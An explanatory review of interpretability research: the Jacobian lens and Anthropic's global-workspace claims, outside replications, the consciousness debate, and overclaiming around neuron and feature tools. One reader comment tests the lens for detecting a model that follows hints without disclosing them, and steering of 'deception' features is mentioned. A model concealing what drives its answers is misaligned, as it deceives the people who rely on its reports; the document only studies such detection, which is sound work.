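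Anthropic published *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a post for general readers, with an unusually complete set of materials: the paper, open-source code, a Neuronpedia demo on open-weight models and commentaries by invited outsiders. But most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are private, so outsiders could again use the tool but not repeat the main experiments on the same model.

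### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Where the logit lens ignores the remaining layers, the J-lens estimates what they usually do.

Take the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and change it by a small amount $\delta$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and at later ones. At any such position $t'$, the effect is roughly proportional to $\delta$:

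$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The matrix of derivatives is a Jacobian, and it differs from one text to the next. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, and over all pairs of positions in which $t'$ is not earlier than $t$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

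They then insert this average into the logit lens:

$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[J_\ell h_\ell]\,W_U$$

If the remaining layers contributed nothing, $J_\ell$ would leave the direction of every vector unchanged, and the formula would give the same result as the logit lens.

Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the scores of two words by these invented amounts:

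| | Question about legs | Halloween story | Biology textbook | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "eight" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "spider" | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In the question about legs, the push mostly raises "eight", because the model uses the information to answer the question. But only "spider" goes up in all three texts, so it has the highest average and the lens labels the direction "spider". The J-lens therefore lists words that an activation tends to make the model output at some point, in some context, which may not be the words it is about to output.

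The lens has one direction for each token, so its list can show "prompt injection" only as two separate words and may omit a concept that has no one-word name. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them.

### Reading "spider" and replacing it

A week after the release, *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

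The J-lens found the intermediate step earlier, but a readout alone can't show that Gemma used it. The tutorial's author turns to the Claude experiments for that evidence.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which it completes with "8". They then exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside the model. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for these words. The best-fitting amounts of each word in the activation are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. If $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts, the new activation is

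$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The swap would change an activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" to one with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and leave the rest unchanged. After the swap, Claude answered "6". So Claude was using something along the "spider" direction to work out the number of legs.

The swap might have changed the answer directly, without any reasoning about animals, if the "spider" direction overlapped with the direction for "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped intermediate words and final answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer in the median case. If both swaps had worked by altering the answer, they should have taken effect at the same depth.

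### How well the swaps worked

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the brain as specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all these systems can read. If a language model has such a workspace, one change to its contents should affect many different tasks.

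Anthropic illustrates this by swapping "France" for "China". Questions about the capital, language, continent and currency then produced "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". The post gives no overall success rate. In the paper, which tested 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, a swap at ordinary strength produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength raised this to 101 (53%).

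Countries worked best and number words worked poorly, so the four-for-four example is a favourable case. Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly present in the activation. Claude may handle small numbers outside the supposed workspace, or represent them in directions that the J-lens doesn't find.

Other results also limit the claim:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Two-step questions on which a swap gave the matching answer | 54% for Haiku 4.5, 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
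| Lens directions active at once in the middle layers | about 25 |
| Unrelated words from a list present at once | about 6 |
| Activation variance explained by the active directions | at most 10% |

Gurnee and colleagues use the name *J-space* for the set of activations you can build from a small number of lens directions, usually no more than 25. The last row means that most of the variation in Claude's activations lies outside J-space.

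The small part of an activation pattern that lies in the J-space seems to matter a great deal for what Claude can report. Gurnee and colleagues split the usual activation pattern for a concept into a J-space part, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and replaced one of the two parts with the corresponding part for a different item. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. However, the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size, so the test compares the effects of the two directions and doesn't measure how much each part contributes in ordinary use.

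The most persuasive evidence for a workspace comes from a task that doesn't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and asked for a famous author in that language. Claude named Gabriel García Márquez, but it named Victor Hugo after they swapped the lens's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to continue the passage, Claude kept writing fluent Spanish even after the swap. They found the same contrast across eight passages. Claude seems to have at least two ways of using the language of a text, and only one depends on the direction the lens finds.

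### What outsiders could repeat

Neel Nanda leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Anthropic invited him to review the paper and sent him an advance draft, which gave him and two junior researchers time to test the method on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, reports mixed results:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
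| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Asking the model to hold a concept in mind while it does something else | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping intermediate words in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate word |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

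Nanda writes that he replicated the core claims. That is generous, since the rhymes and the arithmetic were among the results that had impressed him most in Claude. The two-step result also leaves the loophole open for Qwen. He suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be related. He suggests that the failures may have come from mistakes by his team or Qwen's weaker abilities. These explanations are plausible, but for now the evidence that lens words are steps in a chain of reasoning comes mostly from Claude.

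Even so, the review is favourable. Nanda believes that models have a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, so he recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He also reports a new finding, that the lens for Qwen often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun.

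A reader responded to the prediction about false positives in a comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. In a preregistered analysis, the reader had tested Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that sometimes follows hints without mentioning them. The control inputs contained no hints but carried the labels of matching inputs that did. The lens scored 0.591 on these controls (interval 0.532 to 0.659), which the reader described as chance. The reader concluded that the lens had not produced any false signs of concealment.

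"Near chance" would be more accurate. If 0.5 represents guessing, as it does on the usual scale for detectors, the whole interval is slightly above it. A low score on the controls also doesn't show that the lens detects hidden behaviour when it is present, because a lens that produced random words would also score low.

*J-Lens* (2026), a LessWrong post by someone who is neither an AI researcher nor a developer, describes a failed replication on GPT-2. The author checked the code well, for example by confirming that replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gave exactly the logit lens. The author measured how highly each lens ranked the word the model predicted next. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

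But Gurnee and colleagues had reported that the J-lens predicts the next word worse than the logit lens through most of the model, and they consider this an advantage. A lens that shows "spider" when the answer is "8" fails a next-word test even if "spider" is the right intermediate step. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the next few words. That result is more relevant because $J_\ell$ includes effects on later positions, but an intermediate word may never appear in the text. A better test would use prompts with a known intermediate step, as the original paper does. The post's results are too weak to show that the method "does not work" on these models.

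Other outsiders have shown that the method needs little equipment. The code repository *JLence* contains a version written from scratch for a Mac, which works with Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters. Its validation suite checks the Jacobian calculation, but a correct calculation doesn't guarantee that the words the lens produces accurately reflect the model's reasoning.

### From "workspace-like" to consciousness

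In the body of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues call the representations "workspace-like" and write that the J-space shares "only some" of the structure that the theory attributes to the brain. They "take no position" on how this relates to subjective experience. The title, however, drops the "-like" and refers to language models in general, although nearly all the evidence is from Claude. Lindsey's earlier paper on introspection generalized in a similar way.

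Anthropic's post makes even bolder claims. It says that when a J-space pattern becomes active, Claude has the corresponding word "on its mind", and that the lens reveals "what Claude is thinking but not saying". It also describes "deleting the J-space entirely" and says Claude then lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". In the experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, within a limited band of layers. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but Claude did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working.

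*J-Space* opens with "this time the headlines say they found consciousness". In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) complains that the press implied felt experience was all language models still lacked. Neither piece quotes a headline, so these remarks are evidence of how the coverage struck two readers, but not of how many articles made such claims.

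### The case for a conscious workspace

Two of the invited commentators, who had helped to develop the brain-based version of workspace theory, went further than Anthropic. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. In their theory, being conscious of information means that it has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". A conscious machine would need to make selected information available throughout the system and to monitor itself.

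They see strong evidence of the first ability. Gurnee and colleagues searched only for representations that Claude could put into words, but found that Claude also used them in its reasoning, while routine tasks did not depend on them. For example, Claude has to keep track of a line's length to know where to break it. The lens shows no number while Claude is continuing the text, but numbers appear when someone asks how long the line is.

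Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of "ignition", the brain's sudden, all-or-nothing response when a person becomes aware of a stimulus. Anthropic's researchers added a test after their first draft, in which they gave the model a blend of two country names. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other.

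The evidence for self-monitoring is weaker. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. The lens showed "damn" in 82% of trials and a word beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% before Claude's training as an assistant. Dehaene and Naccache treat this as a form of error monitoring. But the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so the study had hardly any successes to compare with the failures. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the words could be a reaction to the instruction itself.

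Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences between Claude and people. Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and no brain-like activity that continues without input. They think any sense of self it has must be very unlike a human one. But they don't accept that felt experience is a further ingredient that Claude could lack. They expect the "hard problem" of explaining experience to disappear once scientists can explain in detail how conscious information is processed, and they suspect that people who insist on something extra are holding on to a form of dualism.

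The commentary's argument is clear, but its authors are not neutral. The paper supports their own theory, and they exchanged drafts with Anthropic and proposed some of the experiments.

### Hoel's objection

Hoel argues that the J-lens cannot test a theory of consciousness. Such a test compares the theory's prediction of what a system is conscious of with separate evidence, usually the system's own reports. The J-lens picks out internal states by their tendency to produce reports. If consciousness just is the availability of information for report, the prediction and the evidence come from the same source, so they could never conflict and the theory would be unfalsifiable.

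The Jacobian lens labels a direction "soccer" because, on average, that direction makes the model say "soccer". So if the lens shows "soccer" just before Claude says that it was thinking of soccer, the match is less of a successful prediction than it appears.

Hoel finds support for this in the paper. The logit lens measures even more directly what a model is ready to say, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it captures much of the same structure. They exclude the last few layers from the workspace because the Jacobian lens mostly shows the next word there, and they concede that their choice of boundary was "somewhat post-hoc". Hoel thinks little besides this exclusion separates their account from the trivial theory that a system is conscious of whatever it is about to say.

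He offers simple explanations for other results too. Ignition might just be the model settling on one reading of an ambiguous input. The apparent broadcasting might arise because later layers are more likely to use information that is close to being reported.

The circularity argument is convincing against anyone who uses the J-lens as a consciousness detector, but less so against the paper's claims about what the representations do. Reportable information could easily play no part in reasoning, although Hoel asks how that is possible. Anthropic's post compares such information to a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. The claim that the lens directions affect reasoning is not trivial, because the swaps could have shown that they don't, and in 116 of 192 trials the matching answer didn't appear.

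Hoel's other argument concerns open-weight models. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens directions at different layers of Sonnet 4.5 and found three distinct blocks, which they call sensory, workspace and motor. An outsider then ran Anthropic's code on a range of open models and found no sharp division of this kind, though many of those models converse much like Claude. Hoel argues that if the three blocks are a sign of consciousness, systems that talk in similar ways would be judged differently, and nobody could tell whether to trust the theory or the evidence from how the systems talk.

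He cautions that the analysis isn't an exact replication. But Nanda also found a messier pattern in Qwen, with four or five overlapping bands, and Gurnee and colleagues mention that the transitions are more gradual in some models. These results don't refute the main finding, because a model could have a shared working memory without sharp blocks, but they make it harder to justify a title about language models in general.

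### Access and felt experience

Much of this dispute depends on what people mean by "conscious". The philosopher Ned Block distinguished *access consciousness* from *phenomenal consciousness*. Information is access-conscious if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to be in pain.

Blindsight is an example of a lack of access. Some people with damage to the brain's visual areas can guess where an object is better than chance, although they report seeing nothing. Information about the object affects their behaviour, but they can't describe it or deliberately reason with it. Claude's handling of line length has a similar structure, because the count affects where it breaks the line but doesn't appear in the J-space.

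The argument from the J-lens to felt experience has two premises:

1. Claude has a workspace that makes information available for report and reasoning.
2. Any system with such a workspace has felt experience.

All the experiments concern the first premise. Dehaene and Naccache accept something close to the second premise on philosophical grounds. People who believe that consciousness requires living tissue reject the second premise, so even a perfect workspace in Claude would not convince them that it is conscious.

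Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness while they removed the strongest lens directions. Claude still wrote fluently, but its language became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described how another person felt on opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. So the lens directions help Claude write about experience, whether it is describing itself or someone else. Like Berg and colleagues' steering of "deception" features, the experiment changed what a model wrote about experience. Treating either result as a test of felt experience requires a further assumption.

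### Whether the public demo spread the claim

The demo probably had little to do with the headlines. *J-Space* and Hoel describe coverage about consciousness in models like Claude, while the demo runs on open models such as Qwen. A visitor who types in the spider prompt gets lists of words for each layer, and words like "legs" or "claws" don't suggest felt experience to someone who hasn't heard of global workspaces. That idea came from the paper's title and from Anthropic's post, which opens by comparing Claude's processing with the reader's brain.

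Journalists could also have avoided the mistake, because Anthropic states in the introduction that the results don't settle whether Claude "feels anything at all" and explains the difference between access and experience in a later section. Any headline that announced the discovery of consciousness left out this warning, which is more prominent than the one in the announcement of natural language autoencoders.

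People who ran the lens were fairly restrained in their claims about consciousness. *J-Space* concluded "No soul was detected!", and Nanda wrote that the lens paper had hardly changed his views on consciousness in models. But people who publish replications are not typical visitors, and nobody appears to have asked other visitors what they concluded.

The demo did contribute to a more ordinary overclaim. In a comment on *J-Space*, a reader described using Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen3.6-27B to debug a math-heavy prompt. The reader concluded that the J-space "clearly shows" whether a model lacks information or has understood the task and made an arithmetic slip, then built a system that used these readouts to improve a smaller model's prompts and tools automatically. After the reader added a calculator to the model's tools, "calculator" and "calculation" appeared in the lens while, in the reader's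 account, the model was deciding to use it.

Adding the tool presumably also added a description of a calculator to the prompt, which alone might make those words appear in the lens. The reader could have checked this by offering the calculator for a task that didn't need one. If the same words appeared, they would not be evidence of a decision.

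## Replication, correction and overclaiming across the releases

Public tools make results easier to check and easier to overinterpret. Within a week of Anthropic's release of the Jacobian lens, a tutorial writer had used it to see "spider" appear inside Gemma. Another user overinterpreted the lens, concluding that it clearly shows whether a model has understood a task. One way to compare the two effects is to measure how soon outsiders tested each result and how long the most visible overclaim went uncorrected.

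The newest result in the comparison is from October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can directly understand most individual neurons in modern models. In China, 高 (2026) covered the essay in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a headline that translates in part as "AI is not a black box, 99% of neurons are clearly visible".

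| Result | Published | Usable tools | First test by others | What they found | Most visible overclaim | Public correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | March 2025 | 29 May 2025 | By August 2025 | Many findings held, but small models had less interesting mechanisms | Maleness is Gemma's "default" | Only on side issues |
| Injected thoughts | 2025 | None for Claude | 2025 | Injection pushed small models towards "yes" in general | "Current language models", from tests of Claude alone | 2026 |
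| "Deception" features | 2025 | Before the result | No rerun found | | The result is the opposite of role-play | None found |
| Natural language autoencoders | 7 May 2026 | Same day | By September 2026 | The text didn't support 76% to 93% of claims | The tool reveals models' actual thoughts | After five months |
| Jacobian lens | 6 July 2026 | Same day | Before publication, by invitation | Some results held on Qwen, but rhymes and arithmetic failed | Headlines about consciousness | After about a week |
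| Readable neurons | October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 23 November 2026, by Shone and Dunlap | Neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once | 99% of neurons are visible | Within four days |

Corrections came no sooner when tools were available. The fastest correction followed the neuron essay and came weeks before Goodfire published its atlas of a language model's neurons. The claims about natural language autoencoders went uncorrected for five months, although anyone could use the tool from the first day. Most of these overclaims misstate what a paper found, so correcting them depends more on reading the paper carefully than on having a working demo. A demo is more useful when the result itself is wrong.

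Whether anyone repeated an experiment doesn't seem to have depended on whether the tools were available. Anthropic gave outsiders no way to inject thoughts into Claude, but several groups wrote their own versions of the experiment for open models, since the method needs little more than a steering vector and a prompt. The "deception" experiment used a public model and public features, yet nobody appears to have published a rerun.

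Six cases can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. All six drew enough attention to leave a record, and people have had less than two months to test the newest. Famous results are probably tested and exaggerated more often, whether or not tools are available.

No study appears to have compared interpretability results released with public tools to similar results released without them. A researcher could pair papers that had a public demo with papers of the same year, topic and publicity that didn't, then count tests, failures and corrections over the next 12 months. This comparison could still be biased, because laboratories may build demos mainly for the results they trust most.

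### Who repeats a result, and what they repeat

An invited reviewer, as Nanda was for the Jacobian lens paper, can find problems before publication, and the commentators Dehaene and Naccache proposed some of that paper's experiments. But the laboratory picks the reviewer, and someone who has helped shape a study is no longer fully independent of it. Outsiders start later and may misunderstand the method, as one did in the failed GPT-2 replication by testing next-word prediction. Their advantage is that the laboratory has no say in who they are or what they try.

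Rerunning the supplied notebook on the same model shows whether the code produces the published numbers, but it also repeats any mistake in the code. Writing the code from scratch can expose such a mistake. Finding out whether a result holds for language models in general requires testing other models.

Some invented numbers show how much these tests differ. Suppose a reader gives a general claim a 50% chance of being true. A rerun of the notebook succeeds 98% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false, since the same code and model nearly always give the same output. A test on a new model succeeds 70% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the reader's new estimate:

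| | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the notebook | 52% | 17% |
| Test on a new model | 78% | 27% |

A successful rerun barely changes the estimate. A failed rerun lowers it more than a failed test on a new model does. The new test can fail for uninteresting reasons, such as a poor choice of layer, which probably spoiled the Llama-405B test of injected thoughts.

Replication is also becoming easier. Lin and colleagues describe software by Zach Goldfine, who was learning interpretability from a course, that lets a user ask an AI coding agent to replicate a named paper on a small model and submit the results. Goldfine's first attempt was a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, covering six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Neuronpedia plans to list such replications in a public directory. Lin and colleagues were still waiting to see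 the software benchmarked against replications people did by hand or with AI assistance, so it was not yet clear how far to trust its results.

### What open weights can settle

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) worked out which conclusions different kinds of access support in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They call a model closed if outsiders can only send it text and read its replies. Experiments on a closed model can show that some system is able to do a task (an existence proof), but they can't support claims about internal mechanisms.

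Outsiders can't see the internal states of closed models such as GPT-4. Hidden instructions and filters may also shape the replies, and the company may change the model. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Performance differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of the same model. Both of those versions of GPT-3.5 are now unavailable, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

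Anthropic's researchers can see inside Claude, although it is closed to everyone else. For outsiders, their experiments are close to proof that at least one family of models behaves this way. Lindsey's phrase "current language models" and the Jacobian lens paper's title are both broader than that, and only tests on other models can support the broader claim.

Michaelov and colleagues rate open weights as only "sometimes" sufficient for claims about mechanisms. A researcher may also need the training data, saved copies of the model from different stages of training, or several training runs with different random seeds. For example, the Llama-405B post suggests that Anthropic's post-training may explain why Claude notices injected thoughts. Testing this directly would require Claude's weights from before and after that training. Michaelov and colleagues also recommend reporting the hardware,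 the software and any rounding of the weights, since these can change a model's behaviour even when everyone uses the same download.

### What usage figures measure

Neuronpedia's totals imply that users created about 2,500 attribution graphs a week in the first two weeks and a few hundred a week over the next eight. The page had no steering controls during that time, so many of the graphs probably went untested. The totals include every graph, whether or not its user read it correctly.

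There appears to be no published count of papers that use public feature sets. Such a count would be hard to interpret because it would include papers that criticize them. Tian and colleagues, for example, used Google's Gemma Scope to show that some well-labelled features often fail to activate on text that matches their labels.

### How specialists read neurons

Judging how much inexperience contributes to these errors requires knowing how often specialists make them with the same kinds of tool. The closest thing to a measured rate comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google studied neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018.

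The researchers read the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, as visitors to a feature page do. With questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. With sentences from novels, the top examples described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

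The researchers then looked for patterns in 87 sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top examples for a neuron, others contained the top examples for a random direction in activation space, and the rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it contained top examples or random sentences.

| What the set contained | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
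|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is poor evidence that the neuron stands for one concept. Across four collections of text, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average. They attribute these results partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ between collections.

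The annotators also contributed, since at least one of them saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. The six annotators averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set. Not all of these were mistakes, because a pattern could be as slight as similar sentence length, and random sentences from one source may share a topic. The figures also come from one old model, and they measure how readily specialists see patterns, not how often they publish wrong conclusions.

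Some meanings did stay the same when the text changed. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose, which is far more than chance would produce.

### Features from random networks

Many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they often judge by how well software can label their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

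In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. Scores then fell to near chance, so the score does measure something.

Much of what it measures may be simple. Even a random network preserves information about which word it received, so a feature can fire on "stop" and earn an accurate label. To identify such features, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens:

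$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the feature's activity on token $i$. A feature that fires only on "stop" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random models, entropy tended to be lower, and features did not become more complex with depth.

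A label such as "the word stop" can be correct even for a random network, so a good score is not evidence that the model learned the concept.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 features they had chosen. In their more realistic test, some features were much more common than others. Four SAE designs each captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

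They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with one component fixed at random values or kept close to them. These restricted SAEs scored almost the same as ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. The scores are therefore a poor test of whether an SAE found the right features. They don't show that training achieves nothing, because the restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal. In one version, each feature's direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction $r$. If $t$ is a useful direction at right angles to $r$, the vector $0.8r + 0.6t$ satisfies that rule and still has a similarity of 0.6 with $t$.

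*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such findings to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Standard software found apparent responses in its brain because nobody had corrected for the large number of tests. Browsing features creates the same risk. If one feature in 10,000 fits a user's theory by luck, a dictionary of 131,000 features will contain about 13 that do.

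Specialists don't always agree on what counts as a mistake when using causal methods, so nobody can calculate an expert error rate for them. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some forms of patching can produce "interpretability illusions". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that, under their definition, even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions.

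### The cat-and-car neuron

A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic and explained it by superposition, the overlap of unrelated concepts. Superposition led many of them to sparse autoencoders.

Cammarata helped establish that explanation but now rejects it. In his new account, the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. He has also changed his mind about a circuit he found with Chris Olah in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. They had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron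 reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. A neuron may respond to several things without superposition, for instance because it tracks a concept the observer doesn't have. In an example from the discussion of the post, someone who doesn't understand entropy notices that it also rises when two gases mix and decides that entropy is polysemantic.

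If the V-shape account is right, the neuron should respond to V shapes without a cat or car, and respond less to cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V. Anyone with the network can check both predictions.

Cammarata's broader claim rests on newer models. He retrained InceptionV1 with a more modern design and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. 高's headline applied that figure to AI in general. For the language model Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neurons have one main job, with positive and negative activations counted separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI put the share of interpretable neurons in a language model at about 1.7%. The models and tools have changed since then, but Cammarata notes that the share also depends on how weak an activation has to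 be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one thing.

Other specialists were less impressed. According to the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how those neurons produce an answer together. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far and that the role of combinations of neurons is still an open question. The essay's text describes it as a "working hypothesis", but its title is much less cautious.

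In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised the problem that had misled the readers of BERT's neurons, which is that the result may depend on the text. People want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which ordinary text may not cover. Goodfire's follow-up study partly addresses this problem. Tigges and colleagues used descriptions of neurons to write new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions worked beyond that collection. But they also acknowledged that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

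In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that readable neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Either Cammarata's current view of the cat-and-car neuron or his earlier one may be wrong. He had full access to the network and years of experience both times, so inexperience can't explain the error.

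### Inexperience or method

If specialists make the same mistake with the same kind of display, the method is probably at fault. If a short explanation prevents the mistake, inexperience is the better explanation. By these standards, the errors divide roughly as follows:

| Mistake | Among non-experts | Among specialists | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding cells or axes | More than half of surveyed practitioners misdescribed a score axis | None documented | Inexperience |
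| Answering a question the display can't answer | 71.3% of such questions with importance bars | Not measured | Mostly inexperience |
| Naming a neuron or feature from its top examples | Not measured | Neuron 221, and the addition feature that Anthropic's researchers misnamed | Method |
| Treating a high score as proof | "Mostly trust" descriptions that score above 0.85 | Label scores as evidence of learned features | Method |
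| Generalising from too few cases | Gemma's "male default" | "Current language models" | Neither |

The second row is attributed only "mostly" to inexperience because about half of the answers were still wrong after a chatbot had explained the chart's limits. More training in reading feature pages wouldn't have helped users find the other meanings of neuron 221, because the page would have contained examples from only one kind of text.

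Overgeneralising has little to do with the tools. Lindsey knew that he had tested only Claude, and the Gemma post described its work as a small informal experiment, but both used wording that covered more than had been tested.

These comparisons can't show what share of misreadings comes from inexperience, because the specialists and the non-experts did different tasks. To measure it, researchers could give both groups the same questions about the same feature pages, including some made from a random network.

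## Documentation and displays that could reduce misreading

Some misreadings are easier to prevent by changing the display than by teaching the reader. For instance, a page with examples from several kinds of text could have revealed the other meanings of neuron 221. Public sites have adopted few of the possible fixes, and researchers have tested hardly any of them on people reading feature pages or attribution graphs.

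### What Neuronpedia's pages showed in 2026

The table describes copies of Neuronpedia's pages saved in 2026, and the dated copies are from March to June. Some details may have changed since then, as the Neuronpedia home page of 28 November lists newer tools such as the Jacobian lens.

| | Feature page | Attribution-graph page | Prose-description page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | None on the four pages checked | Replacement and completeness, through the programming interface | None |
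| Share unexplained | None | Completeness measures it | None |
| Random baseline | None | None in the steering instructions | None |
| Text behind the result | Name of the dataset and number of prompts | The user's own prompt | The user's own conversation |
| Warning | None | Guide and Info buttons, one click away | One line under the output, with the limitations one click away |

A Neuronpedia page for a Gemma 2 2B feature shows the label "Sr" followed by "No Scores". It does show that the examples come from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, and that the feature fires on 0.231% of tokens. If that percentage comes from the same prompts, the feature fired about 4,800 times, and the top examples are a tiny, unusual subset of those activations. Another Neuronpedia page labels a Qwen feature "say Jordan" and lists both the labelling method and the model that wrote the label as "unknown".

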